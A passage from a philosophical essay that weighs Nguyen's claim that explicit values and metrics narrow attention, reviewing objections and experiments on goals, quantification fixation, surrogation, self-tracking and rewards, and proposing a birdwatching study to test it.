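If she divides her attention evenly between movement, difficulty and the company of her friends, she attends to movement on about 33 outings and has about a 97 percent chance of making the discovery. If she adopts a difficulty score and attends to movement only once, her chance is 10 percent. The table also includes cases in between and a column for a good that is ten times harder to discover.

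| Outings on which she attends to movement | Chance of discovery at 10% per outing | Chance of discovery at 1% per outing |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 97% | 28% |
| 22 | 90% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

If each attentive outing has a 10 percent chance of leading to the discovery, moderate narrowing does little harm. A score that took away a third of her attentive outings would lower her overall chance only from 97 to 90 percent, and it would have to take away nearly all of them before she became likely to miss the discovery. At 1 percent per outing, losing a third of the attentive outings lowers her overall chance by close to a third. If this is roughly how discovery works, explicit values endanger subtle goods far more than obvious ones. This gives Nguyen some support, since his examples are mostly subtle, but it also means that a climber whose attention has narrowed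 badly will still notice that the view from the top is beautiful.

The calculation assumes that each outing is independent of the others, which is unrealistic. Learning to appreciate movement probably takes practice, so ten attentive outings in a row teach more than ten scattered over several years. In that case a score does more damage than the table suggests. On the other hand, the climber's attention to movement never falls quite to zero. If she keeps climbing for 1,000 outings and attends to movement on one in every hundred, her chance of making the discovery reaches 65 percent, so the score has delayed it more than prevented it. The score may also be the reason she climbs at all. If she would never have started without a grade to chase, even one attentive outing leaves her better off.

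Nguyen made the discovery even though he had been living by the scale. He hadn't gone looking for his misery or for the other climber's advice. This counts against any strong version of the argument, in which an explicit value cuts its holder off from whatever might correct it. It is less damaging to a weaker version, because he could learn very little from the misery alone. He experienced it as inadequacy, as anyone who judged himself by difficulty would if he failed to progress, and a climber who feels inadequate could easily decide to train harder. An explicit value can determine how people interpret the feelings that might have led them to correct it, and this may be a bigger obstacle to learning than any limit on what they notice.

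### Why an explicit value can seem finished

The four steps leave open what the person believes, since she might have no motive to look for gaps in her value and still accept that it probably has some. Nguyen adds a claim about belief. In the Oslo notice, he argues that making a value explicit represents it as finalized, as though no one had anything more to learn from the world about what matters. He calls the resulting attitude closed-mindedness. A footnote to the 2024 paper describes the danger more plainly as making it easy to dismiss new candidates for value.

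He contrasts metrics with ordinary phrases such as "a good education", which can reasonably mean learning useful things to one student and indulging her curiosity to another. A student who wants a good education and hears about a pottery class has to think about whether pottery belongs in one, whereas a student who wants the highest possible grade point average only has to ask whether the class is an easy A. Because "a good education" is vaguer, the first student has to keep working out what it includes, and she may change her mind about what education is for as she does so.

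The effect may have a psychological explanation. In an earlier paper, *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen argues that people use the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have investigated a matter enough. They have good reason to, since the feeling normally comes with understanding and nobody has time to investigate everything. But someone who makes a belief system seem clearer than it is can get others to stop inquiring before they find its flaws.

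That paper is about belief systems and the people who exploit them. The most plausible way to extend its argument to values is to separate the question of how to tell whether a person has met a goal from the question of whether the goal is worth having. A target of ten thousand steps completely answers the first question but doesn't address the second. If a walker's sense of clarity about the first spreads to the second, then even if nobody is manipulating her, she'll feel that she has settled what exercise is for when she has only settled how to count it.

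The claim that the feeling spreads in this way is testable. It would be false if people with explicit goals revised them as readily as other people revise vaguer ones. A good test would have to look at whether people ever change their goals. Asking them whether their goals might be incomplete isn't enough, because nearly everyone will say yes. Most head teachers would agree that exam results aren't everything, for example, but in application capture people keep saying such things while letting the metric guide what they do.

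Nguyen's abstracts also use "explicit" and "clear" almost interchangeably, but something can be clear without being explicit. McGuiggan's *Scientific, Poetic, and Philosophical Clarity* argues that technical terms are only one route to clarity. Poetry can be perfectly clear without them, because poets use rhythm, ambiguity and other resources of language. A climber might convey exactly what she loves about a route, so that a friend sees it too, without stating any criterion for a good climb. If clarity by itself closed minds, her description should do so as much as a difficulty grade does. It seems more likely to make the friend look for similar routes, so fixed criteria are a more plausible cause than clarity.

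### Error metabolism

The researcher Nora Ammann gives a version of the argument that relies less on how explicit values appear to people. She developed it while writing about how AI might affect the ways people's values change. She starts from the claim that people rarely state a value correctly on the first attempt, because their minds are limited and the world is complicated. They therefore need some way to notice mistakes and correct them in the next attempt. She calls this capacity "error metabolism", a term from the philosopher William Wimsatt.

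Attention matters because people can't correct what they don't notice. Ammann imagines a reader who is convinced that only Greek mythology is worth reading. He reads nothing else, so he never finds out that he might have enjoyed magical realism or the French existentialists. Her institutional example is the grade point average, which directs students and teachers towards whatever the grades reflect and may crowd out wisdom, curiosity and a sense of civic duty. Ammann calls an explicit value "sticky" when people can't correct it. It keeps dominating their reasoning while whatever it omits weakens from neglect. She sees the harm as a loss of self-determination, since people become less able to direct changes in their own values.

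This version has an advantage over Nguyen's because it doesn't require anyone to think that the explicit value is final. Teachers could know that grades omit curiosity and still lose the ability to recognize a curious pupil because they no longer practise it. The harm depends on how wrong the original statement of the value was and how well people can correct it, and both vary widely.

Ammann argues that making a value explicit tends to narrow attention in practice unless people take care to prevent it. She allows that people might state their values explicitly while strengthening their error metabolism in some other way, and that this might solve the problem completely. If she is right, nothing is inherently wrong with making values fully explicit, and the fault would lie in failing to keep up the means of correcting them.

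Error metabolism also requires a person to work out what went wrong and change it, once she has noticed the error. An explicit value can help with both. A walker who has kept to ten thousand steps for three months and feels no better knows exactly what she tried. Someone who spent the same months "being more active" can't tell whether the idea was bad or whether she never carried it out. Explicit criteria may make errors harder to notice but easier to diagnose, and neither Ammann nor Nguyen shows which effect is usually larger.

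### Objections

The possible benefit for diagnosis suggests a more general objection, that people can criticise a stated value more easily than a vague one. The philosopher Nigel Warburton told Law (2007), in *interview nigel warburton*, that philosophy thrives on debate, and that nobody can properly discuss a claim without knowing what it is. The same is surely true of values. When the humanities departments at Nguyen's university settled on two targets, he could see that creative work was missing because he had a short list to check. If the departments had only promised to help the humanities thrive, he might have assumed for years that they meant to support creative work, while his colleagues assumed something different.

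Nguyen could spot the gap, though, because he already cared about creative work. Value collapse concerns people who have nothing to compare the list with. A lecturer who joined the campaign ten years later, and had only ever heard of the two targets, could reread them many times without seeing anything wrong. A clear statement helps critics who have had the relevant experience, but it doesn't give anyone that experience. So explicitness makes a group's values easier to correct as long as some members still hold other values and people listen to them. It gives much less protection to someone pursuing a value alone, such as a solitary runner with a watch.

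Vague values can also blind people. Nguyen is an example himself. For his first two decades he avoided most physical activity because he thought exercise basically meant running miles on a treadmill to burn calories. This poor idea of what exercise was for kept him away from distance running, which he later found calming, from the thrill of reacting to a difficult trail, and from climbing. He wasn't living by a metric, since he hardly exercised.

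Vague values can also keep people from noticing their failures. A father who wants to be a good father but has never said what that involves can count almost anything he does as success. If he had resolved to be home for dinner four nights a week, he would know when he had failed, but he might overlook what his son needs at other times of day.

Nguyen can reply that he never said vague values keep people open-minded. He needs to claim only that explicit values close people off more, other things being equal. That claim has some plausibility, since the father with the vague value can learn from an unexpected afternoon in the garden without first having to overturn a rule about dinner. But the argument then depends on a comparison that nobody has made. Nguyen has cases of people narrowed by explicit values, and some snobs are narrowed by values they could never have defined.

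The hardest objection for Nguyen is that a value can be explicit and provisional at the same time. A draft budget is explicit down to the last dollar, and everyone who reads it knows it will change. Nguyen's controlled proxies are also explicit and provisional. So is a rule of improvised comedy that he discusses for another purpose, "Yes, and", which requires performers to accept whatever a fellow performer suggests and build on it. A beginner can learn the rule in a minute, yet Nguyen writes that the community worked out its precise form over many years of trial and error, and he assumes that other groups, such as philosophers, would do well to reject it. The rule also directs performers' attention to ideas they would never have had themselves. An explicit value can therefore encourage exploration, if exploration is what it prescribes.

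One could reply that people tend to ignore or forget that a value was provisional, as governments did with the Human Development Index and many wearers did with their Fitbits. But someone else designed those metrics, and their users could not change them. These cases are therefore weaker evidence about a person who writes her own rule and schedules a date to review it.

Even a climber who plans to reconsider her difficulty score after a year may run into trouble. If she has attended only to difficulty, she will have a year's evidence about difficulty and may have no idea what else could matter, however open she is to the possibility. Marking a value as provisional deals with the belief that it is finished, but it doesn't change the four steps. To change those, she would also need to ignore the score on some outings. By the figures in the table, ignoring it on five outings in a hundred would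 raise her chance of finding out about elegant movement from 10 to 41 percent.

### Explicitness, numbers or finality

The cases so far combine several features that might cause the damage, so it helps to look at cases that have only some of them.

People can close off their attention without using numbers. Ammann's reader of Greek myths counts nothing, yet he is completely closed to other literature. Measuring something also doesn't have to narrow attention, since a gardener can weigh her tomatoes every summer out of curiosity and remain open to any pleasure the garden offers. Numbers do seem to matter because of who controls them. Nguyen points out that users can't adjust how Twitter counts likes or how *US News* calculates a rank. A person who learns that such a metric omits something can give it up or live with it, but she can't fix it. This is because an institution controls the metric,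 and she would be just as unable to fix an institution's unnumbered list of approved books.

Explicitness is a more plausible cause, but people can be closed-minded without it. Someone may be certain that he knows real music when he hears it and refuse to listen to anything else, yet be unable to say what makes it real. Explicitness also doesn't always lead to closed-mindedness, as the comedians show.

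In the closed cases, the person takes the value to be complete. The reader in Ammann's example doesn't pick up a novel because he thinks that only Greek myths are worth his time. If he just thought that they were very much worth reading, he could still pick one up, even with fixed and exact views about which myths to read. Similarly, a climber who wants to reach a certain grade has an explicit goal, but he has a closed mind only if he thinks that the grade is all there is to good climbing. People can also treat a value as complete without having thought about it, by never acting on anything else, so this diagnosis covers the silent cases as well as the dogmatic ones.

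Explicitness is then best seen as a risk factor. It makes other pursuits easy to dismiss, because anyone can quickly check that the pottery class won't raise her average. It may also make a value feel so clear and settled that people stop inquiring. Both effects are plausible, and they could be large among people surrounded by scores at work. But they don't show that fully explicit values are inherently flawed, which was the possibility Nguyen set out to explore.

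He could defend the stronger thesis by calling a value "hyper-explicit" only if its holder treats the stated criteria as all that matters. The link with closed-mindedness would then hold almost by definition, but a walker who wants her ten thousand steps and knows there is more to health would no longer be an example of the problem. Without that change, he needs evidence that people who spell out a value explore less than people who care about it just as much but leave it vague.

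## Experiments on numbers, goals and attention

Psychologists and accounting researchers have run many experiments on how rewards, goals and numbers affect attention and choice. These experiments weren't testing value collapse, and most looked for effects within a single session. Some found that attention shifted for a fraction of a second, and others found that people's choices changed. Nguyen's argument depends on a much longer effect, in which someone who has lived by an explicit value for months or years ends up caring about fewer things than she would have without it.

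### Rewarded colours

White supports the claim that values direct attention with an experiment from vision research. In *Value-driven attentional capture*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) trained 26 people to find a red or green target on a screen and report whether the line inside it was vertical or horizontal. Correct answers earned money. For half the participants, red targets usually paid 5 cents and green ones 1 cent, and for the other half the amounts were reversed. Nobody told them about this pattern. After 1,008 rounds the payments stopped, and participants now had to find the odd shape out among six. The experimenters told them to ignore colour. In half of the rounds, one of the other five shapes was red or green.

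The old rewards still slowed people down. They took 665 milliseconds on average when neither colour was present, 673 when the low-paying colour was, and 681 when the high-paying colour was. The high-paying colour slowed them by 16 milliseconds, or about 2.4 percent, and they made no more mistakes than before. The researchers found nearly the same delay in 24 new people after only 240 rounds of training with doubled payments. Nineteen of them still showed it when they came back 4 to 21 days later. Ten others did the long training for a flat fee of 25 dollars and showed no delay, which suggests that the payments, and not just the habit of looking for red and green, caused it.

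Ten people is a small sample for that conclusion. *Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* repeats the objection that people selected the rewarded colour many times in training, so its familiarity as a target might distract them. *Value-based attention capture* answers much of this objection. In one of its two experiments, colours that had been unrewarded targets could also distract people, but colours that had earned money distracted them more. Colours linked to losing money did not draw attention in this way. This is a problem for treating reward as a stand-in for value, because people also care about not losing money. *Visual attention*, a recent review of the field, still lists the phenomenon as a topic of debate.

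The effect can also wear off. A follow-up, *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011), used distractors that also stood out visually. A distractor previously tied to a high payout slowed people more than one tied to a low payout, but this difference faded over several hundred rounds.

These experiments give some support to the claim that values direct attention, though White concedes that they somewhat conflate value with reward, and attaching a few cents to a colour is very different from caring about health. They don't support the claim that explicit values sharply limit attention. The participants had an explicit goal, to find the odd shape, but their attention strayed to a colour that had once earned them money. By analogy, a walker who used to love opera but now organises her life around her step count might still notice an aria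 from an open window.

White would more naturally compare the old reward to a count of likes and the new task to everything else in a user's life. On that reading, the experiment shows a reward drawing a person's attention while they are trying to do something else. But people in the experiment still found the odd shape, slightly later, whereas someone whose values have collapsed doesn't look for anything besides the metric.

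### Goals and unnoticed errors

A proofreading study from 1990 comes closer to testing whether explicit goals narrow attention. Barry Staw and Richard Boettger gave students a paragraph, supposedly for a brochure about their business college, that contained grammatical errors and blatant errors of content. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009), a review of the harms of setting goals, reports that students told only to "do your best" were more likely to correct both kinds of error than students given an explicit goal of correcting the grammar or the content. The review doesn't give the size of the difference.

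This is nearly the comparison that Nguyen needs, since the students had the same text and purpose, and only some had fixed criteria. But Staw and Boettger counted corrections, and a student can notice an error without correcting it. Someone asked to fix the grammar may see a basic factual error in the brochure and assume that someone else is checking the facts. Staw and Boettger wrote that goals "inform the individual about what behavior is valued and appropriate". If so, the students may have learned only what the experimenters wanted. Asking them afterwards which errors they had seen would help to show whether they had missed the other errors or had noticed them and left them alone.

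Ordóñez and colleagues also cite an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in which participants watched a video of two teams passing basketballs and counted the passes made by the team in white. Many never saw a person in a gorilla suit walk into the middle of the game and pound their chest. An explicit goal can evidently blind people to something right in front of them. But counting passes takes nearly all of a viewer's concentration for about a minute, while a daily step goal leaves a walker's mind free for most of the day. And anyone who watches the video again without counting will see the gorilla immediately.

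Some research on goals and learning bears on a later claim in Nguyen's argument, that the experiences a person needs to correct an explicit value mostly lie outside it. Ordóñez and colleagues cite several experiments in which people with specific, difficult goals learned complex tasks less well than people who were just doing their best. In one, a simulation of air traffic control, a performance goal interfered with learning. They explain that someone who concentrates on hitting a target is less likely to try other methods that might teach her how to do the task.

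The trainee controllers were learning how to handle planes, and nothing in the task could have taught them whether doing so was worthwhile. This is a limited weakness, because the collapse argument also covers people who only need to learn how to get what they basically want. A bigger problem is that most research of this kind compares specific, difficult goals with vague, easy ones, so the pressure of a difficult target could cause the damage even if its explicitness does not. The proofreading study is more useful here, because correcting only the grammar is a narrower task than doing one's best but not obviously a harder one.

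Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the leading researchers on goal-setting, disputed the review. Hundreds of experiments had found that specific, challenging goals improve performance. Ordóñez and her co-authors replied in *Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* that goals can have both good effects and systematic bad ones. The two sets of findings are compatible, since a goal that concentrates effort on one thing often takes it away from another. Value collapse would require people to keep neglecting the other thing after the goal is gone, which these experiments did not test.

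### Choosing by the number

The best evidence that numbers distort choices comes from Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, who ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants typically chose between two options, each better on one of two attributes. The researchers randomly decided which attribute to give as a number and gave the other in words, letter grades, icons or bars.

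In one experiment, people chose between a cheaper hotel with three stars and a more expensive one with five. Some saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, and others saw the reverse. More than half chose the higher-rated hotel when the ratings were numbers, but only a third did when the prices were numbers. The table gives the results of seven of the main experiments.

| Option | Participants | Chose it when its strong point was a number | Chose it when its weak point was a number |
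|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel with the better rating and higher price | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with the better management grade | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site with better connections | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Engineer likelier to advance but likelier to leave | 1,000 | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Worker with the better score in a maths game | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity with the better finance score (in person) | 701 | 56.7% | 41.4% |
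| The same charity (US national sample) | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% |

Chang and colleagues call this pattern "quantification fixation". The differences range from 12 to 30 percentage points, which is large for a change that leaves the information nearly the same. In the conference experiment, people could even consult a key showing which words matched which scores. Some choices involved real money. Participants who hired a worker earned 5 cents for each trivia question the worker answered correctly, and they earned 6 percent less when the less useful of the worker's two scores was the one shown as a number.

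Another thousand people in the engineer experiment saw either both attributes as numbers or both in words. They chose the engineer likelier to advance 27.9 percent of the time with numbers and 32.7 percent with words, a difference that could be due to chance. So numbers distorted the choice only when they described one attribute and not the other. John and Shelley's step counts also put numbers on only one side.

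People seem to favour numbers because they find them easy to compare. When two proposals for a park had simple scores such as 75/100, 84.1 percent of participants chose the park with greater benefits if the benefits were given in numbers, and 75.0 percent chose it if efficiency was given in numbers instead. With awkward scores such as 51/68, which is the same fraction, the figures were 72.7 and 78.4 percent, so the preference for the quantified attribute disappeared and even slightly reversed. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible to the effect, though their skill with numbers made no detectable difference. These results fit the suspicion that rankings appeal to people because they are easy to compare, and not because people defer to numbers in general.

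In the supplementary results, 72.4 percent of people choosing between restaurants said that cost mattered more than travel time when cost was given as a number, and 76.4 percent said so when travel time was. The difference could easily be chance, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if giving an attribute as a number made it seem more important. Yet switching which attribute was given as a number had strongly affected which restaurant people chose. People apparently misapplied values that hadn't changed, which resembles a brief, mild case of application capture.

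The researchers also tested participants' memory of the hotels. Participants recalled 93.3 percent of the quantified details correctly and 91.7 percent of the others, so they rarely overlooked the attribute without a number, but they gave it less weight. This fits Nguyen's description of people who can see what lies outside an explicit value but give it little energy. It fits badly with any version of the argument in which people stop noticing it. Chang and colleagues did not measure attention directly and suggest studying it in future work.

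These were mostly online surveys lasting two or three minutes, and each participant made one decision about options that the researchers had picked. A version on Facebook and Instagram drew 236 people instead of the planned 1,000, and its difference of about 13 points was not statistically significant. No participant worked with a number for long enough to start caring about it. The experiments make it more plausible that a metric can dominate someone's choices, which the argument for value collapse depends on, but they don't test whether the metric keeps that person from learning anything.

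### Measures that replace strategies

Accounting researchers study something closer to value capture. A company that wants satisfied customers might survey them and report an average score, which a manager may start to treat as if it were customer satisfaction. Choi, Hecht and Tayler named this "surrogation" in *Lost in Translation* (2012). In two experiments, they found that managers were most prone to it when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and less prone when it depended on several.

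Pay complicates these results, because a manager whose bonus depends on the survey score may chase it while knowing that it isn't the same as satisfaction, as law school administrators chased a rank they disliked. But surrogation persisted in these experiments after the incentives were gone, and even when favouring the measure became costly. Paul Black and three colleagues later found that managers can surrogate on a measure just because somebody gives it to them, with no bonus attached. These findings are better evidence than the law schools provide that a metric can take over people's reasoning without an incentive.

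Later experiments suggest that people can resist surrogation. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers who had chosen the strategy themselves surrogated less. To their surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not help. Strategic Finance's *Let me explain!* reports an experiment by Jeremiah Bentley in which people who explained their decisions in words distorted their work less to suit the measure and were less likely to mistake the measure for reality. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* describes an experiment in which a flexible system of performance measures also reduced surrogation.

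*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* used brain scans to compare how people process phrases naming measures and phrases naming strategies. The measure phrases produced activity like that for concrete words, while the strategy phrases produced activity more like that for abstract words. People who took longer and showed more brain activity surrogated less. If that link is causal, surrogation in the laboratory is mostly a lapse that a little effort can correct, because someone who had come to value the measure for its own sake would still prefer it after thinking for longer. But people who surrogate less may simply be those who tend to think harder.

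Adding more measures may not fully solve the problem either. Ordóñez and colleagues describe a stock-picking experiment in which participants had goals for both quantity and quality. When both goals were difficult, they sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal. A manager with several measures can more easily remember that none of them is the strategy, but she may still put most of her effort into the one that is easiest to meet.

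The collapse argument, like value capture, assumes that an explicit value can come to dominate someone's reasoning, and the surrogation experiments support this assumption. But they did not test whether managers stopped having the experiences that could have corrected them. The experiments were also about business strategies, which few people care about in the way they care about health or music.

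### Why none of this shows collapse

None of these studies shows a lasting change in what anyone values. The longest follow-up was three weeks, in the colour experiment, and the lasting effect was a delay of about 16 milliseconds. In the restaurant experiments, people chose differently while giving the same answers about what mattered to them. Bentley's participants changed their beliefs about a measure, which is closer to a change in values, but people can believe that survey scores reflect satisfaction and still care whether customers are satisfied.

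The interviews with law school applicants concern things that people cared about for years, but they include no comparison with similar applicants who never saw a ranking. Laboratory experiments have comparison groups but usually end within an hour. Neither kind of evidence can therefore show that making a value explicit left someone caring about fewer things.

### A direct test

A good test would start with beginners at an activity that offers several rewards, some obvious and some slow to appear. Birdwatching would do. A beginner can count species, but she can also learn songs, follow one pair of birds through a season, or get to know a single pond. Researchers could recruit people who had never tried it, give them all the same app for recording their outings, and assign them at random to four groups:

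- The open group is asked only to become good birdwatchers.
- The rule group learns that a bird counts only if they have never seen the species before, but the app shows no total.
- The score group has the same rule and sees a running total.
- The review group has the rule and the total, with a date every month for reconsidering whether to keep them.

Random assignment would make the groups care about birds equally, on average, at the start. Comparing the open and rule groups would isolate the effect of making the value explicit. The score group would show the effect of adding a number to the rule, and the review group would show how much the results depend on whether people treat a value as finished.

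For six months the researchers would occasionally invite everyone to outings that were unlikely to produce a new species, such as a dawn walk to listen to birdsong or an hour beside a familiar pond, and record who came. Then the app would drop the rule and the total, and the researchers would watch how people chose to spend their time for another three months. They should rely on these choices more than on questionnaires, because asking someone whether she enjoys birdsong could suggest an idea she hadn't considered because of her rule.

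If the score group still ignored birdsong at the end, they might have tried it and preferred lists, in which case their values would be narrow but not collapsed. To find out, the researchers could take a random half of every group on several guided birdsong walks, then follow everybody for another season. If the score group had ignored birdsong because they lacked experience of it, the walks should change their later behavior more than the open group's, since many people in the open group would already have discovered birdsong. Boredom on the walks would suggest that the score group had lost, or never had, the capacity to enjoy birdsong, and not just the motivation to seek it out.

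The experiment could easily contradict Nguyen. If the rule and score groups accepted as many invitations as the open group and ended with equally varied interests, explicit values would not have narrowed attention in this activity. The score might also keep people birdwatching who would otherwise have given up. To avoid missing that benefit, the researchers would have to count everyone who started, including those who dropped out.

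Such a study would need a lot of people. Suppose that half of the open group comes to seek out birdsong, but only 40 percent of the score group does. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 384

where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for those two error rates. Four groups would require about 1,540 people, before allowing for any extra needed to study the guided walks. If the score group's figure fell to 30 percent, about 90 people in each group would be enough. Chang and colleagues recruited 2,000 people for a single survey, but keeping that many in a study for a year or more would cost far more than the 32 cents each that they paid.

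A company that makes step counters could run a cheaper experiment by hiding the count from a random half of willing users for a few months. If those users took up canoeing or dancing more often than the rest, the count had probably been keeping them from these activities. If their habits didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because they had chosen to wear a step counter and might never have wanted to canoe.

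## Whether measuring an activity reduces the wish to do it

A metric might also deaden an activity by making it less fun. Suppose a woman who reads for pleasure starts logging her pages, and after a few weeks reading novels feels like work. She may still know what novels are good for, and she might gladly return to them if she lost the log. With value collapse, she would instead stop having the experiences that show what page counts leave out, and she might still enjoy watching her total rise.

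Losing enjoyment of an activity can protect against value collapse. A reader who dreads her reading log has a reason to question it, just as Nguyen's boredom gave him a reason to question the philosophy rankings. But she may instead give up reading and lose the chance to discover books she would have loved.

### Etkin's experiments

Jordan Etkin, a marketing researcher at Duke University, tested whether measuring an activity reduces the wish to do it in six experiments, published in 2016 as *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*. This account mostly follows *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business.

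In the first experiment, 105 students spent ten minutes colouring simple shapes. While colouring, some of them learned how many shapes they had finished. These students coloured more shapes than the others, but less creatively, and said they enjoyed it less.

In the second experiment, which lasted a day, Etkin asked 95 students to record their thoughts while walking. She offered one group a pedometer, which all but four accepted, and told them to check it regularly. The other group wore pedometers with the display taped shut, supposedly to test their comfort. The students who could see their steps walked farther but enjoyed walking less. In a third experiment, with 100 people, Etkin told some of those with a visible count to check it only if they wanted to, and 71 percent of them later reported checking it regularly. Again, people who could see their steps walked farther and enjoyed it less.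 They also said that walking felt more like work, and they were less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

The other three experiments involved reading. In the largest, 310 people read for eight minutes, some with a running count of their pages. Etkin described reading to one group as fun and to another as useful and educational, and gave a third group no description. The count made reading feel more like work and less enjoyable, except among people who had been told reading was useful. Perhaps a page count suits people who are reading to learn. If so, measurement does no harm to useful activities. But the description may instead have already removed the pleasure that the count would have spoiled.

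Another 236 people read for eight minutes and then for two more without a count. Those who had seen their pages counted read less in the last two minutes. Etkin also had some people hold an eight-digit number in memory during the first eight minutes, to see whether any distraction would spoil the reading. They read less but reported enjoying it just as much, so distraction alone doesn't seem to explain the loss of pleasure. Etkin attributes the loss to the count drawing people's attention to output, which makes a pastime resemble a job.

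In the last experiment, half of 66 readers could check their progress by moving a cursor to the corner of the screen. These readers finished more pages in eight minutes than the others but were less likely to continue when Etkin gave them the choice. They may have been more tired from reading more, or felt they had done enough. Neither explanation would imply a lasting loss of interest in reading.

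Flora and Brown (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, object that Etkin paid her participants, which casts doubt on how much they liked the tasks. Payment can't explain why the measured groups enjoyed the tasks less, because she paid the unmeasured groups too. But nearly all the ratings of enjoyment and interest were around 4 or 5 on a scale where 4 was neutral, so participants liked the tasks only mildly at best. The findings may not apply to activities people love.

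Flora and Brown also point out that people within each group differed from one another by more than the groups did. In several experiments, the standard deviation was more than twice the difference between the averages. The effect can still be real, but this variation limits how well it predicts any one person's response. If the difference is half a standard deviation and the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen unmeasured person will enjoy the task more than a randomly chosen measured one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

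The most serious limitation is how short the activities were. None lasted longer than a day, and most lasted about ten minutes. The experiments are good evidence that a count people didn't ask for can take some of the pleasure out of a light activity while they can see it, but much weaker evidence about the effect on someone who has worn a Fitbit for years.

### Payment, praise and counts

Etkin drew on an older debate about whether rewards undermine intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. In the best-known experiment, in 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied 51 preschool children who already liked drawing with felt-tip markers. Structural Learning's *Overjustification Effect* lists three conditions: some children agreed to draw for an award, some received the same award as a surprise afterwards, and some neither expected nor received one. When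 the researchers put the markers out again during free play a week or two later, the children who had drawn for the award spent about half as much of their time drawing as the others did.

The surprise award did not reduce children's interest in drawing, so receiving a prize was not enough to cause the loss. Lepper and his colleagues reasoned that a child who draws to get an award may conclude that the award was why she drew. If counts work similarly, a total that a walker sees only at the end of the month should reduce her enjoyment of walking less than a count on her wrist, though Etkin did not test this.

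In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments to compare how much people chose to do an activity once a reward was no longer on offer. Rewards for simply taking part lowered this by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing a task by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. Praise raised it by 0.33, though it had less effect on children than on college students.

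Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached a much more favourable conclusion about rewards in their own 1994 meta-analysis. They found harm only from tangible rewards that people expected and received merely for doing a task. Deci and his colleagues objected that this analysis pooled interesting tasks with dull ones, which had no intrinsic interest to undermine. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko responded in 2001 with a new analysis that separated the two. Rewards made people more willing to do the dull tasks. On interesting tasks, expected tangible rewards still did harm when only loosely tied to performance, but not when people earned them by meeting a definite standard.

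The two sides agree on more than their heated dispute suggests. Both find that praise tends to help and that there is some harm when people expect a prize just for doing something they already like. They disagree mainly about rewards for good performance. According to *Intrinsic Motivation, Extrinsic Motivation and the Process of Learning*, Lepper himself came to believe that rewards are neither good nor bad, and that one should first ask whether intrinsic motivation matters for the task at all. It hardly matters for taking out the garbage, for example.

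The drop that follows a reward can be interpreted in more than one way. A more recent paper, *Do monetary incentives undermine performance on intrinsically enjoyable tasks?*, reviews over 100 earlier tests and adds a field experiment in which people were paid for an interesting activity in one session and unexpectedly not paid in the next. People who lose their pay may slack off because they feel cheated, even if they like the activity as much as ever. The results on output, productivity and quitting fitted a standard economic account best. A similar doubt applies to the readers whose page count disappeared after eight minutes, although losing a page count is surely less annoying than losing pay.

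None of these results applies directly to measurement. Payment gives people a reason to do an activity apart from what the activity is like, and praise expresses another person's judgement that they did it well. A count alone does neither, yet Etkin found a similar loss of motivation when no prize was offered. A count can also serve as payment or praise. If an employer pays by the step, the count determines the wage, and if a runner takes a rising total to mean that she is getting fitter, it will feel to her more like praise.

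Jin, Halvari and colleagues (*Self-tracking in effortful activities*, 2020) tested whether a count could encourage people as praise does. They gave people harder tasks than Etkin's and showed some of them a running total of their attempts and correct answers. Among 226 American adults who solved maths problems for seven minutes, the total raised women's enjoyment from 4.17 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale. Men's enjoyment fell from 4.84 to 4.29, a drop that could be due to chance. The total also made women feel more competent, which seemed to account for much of the difference between the sexes.

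The difference between women and men probably came from their expectations. Women had expected to solve fewer problems than men did, although they performed equally well, so the total compared more favorably with what they had expected. In another experiment, with 327 people and a word puzzle, Jin and colleagues told some participants beforehand that they had outperformed 90 percent of the others. The running total again increased enjoyment among women who hadn't been told this, from 4.03 to 4.73, but made no clear difference among women who had. A count apparently raises enjoyment when it shows people that they are better at something than they had expected.

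This helps to explain Etkin's results, since people learn little about their abilities from the number of shapes they have coloured in. When Jin and colleagues made a riddle task easier by adding hints, the total did not make women feel more competent. Their evidence also has weaknesses. The effects depend on dividing people by sex, several of the tests count only changes in the predicted direction, and every task lasted only minutes.

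### Evidence that tracking helps

People who track an activity usually do more of it. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb, Chang and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 138 experiments, which had 19,951 participants in total. Each experiment randomly assigned some people to a programme that encouraged them to monitor their progress towards a goal. These programmes improved goal attainment by 0.40 standard deviations, which puts the average participant ahead of about 66 percent of the comparison group. They worked better when people physically recorded their progress or made the results public.

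This is compatible with Etkin's results, in which the measured groups also did more. Harkin and colleagues asked whether people reached their goals, and a person can reach a goal while disliking the work. People also monitor many goals, such as losing weight, that they don't expect to enjoy pursuing.

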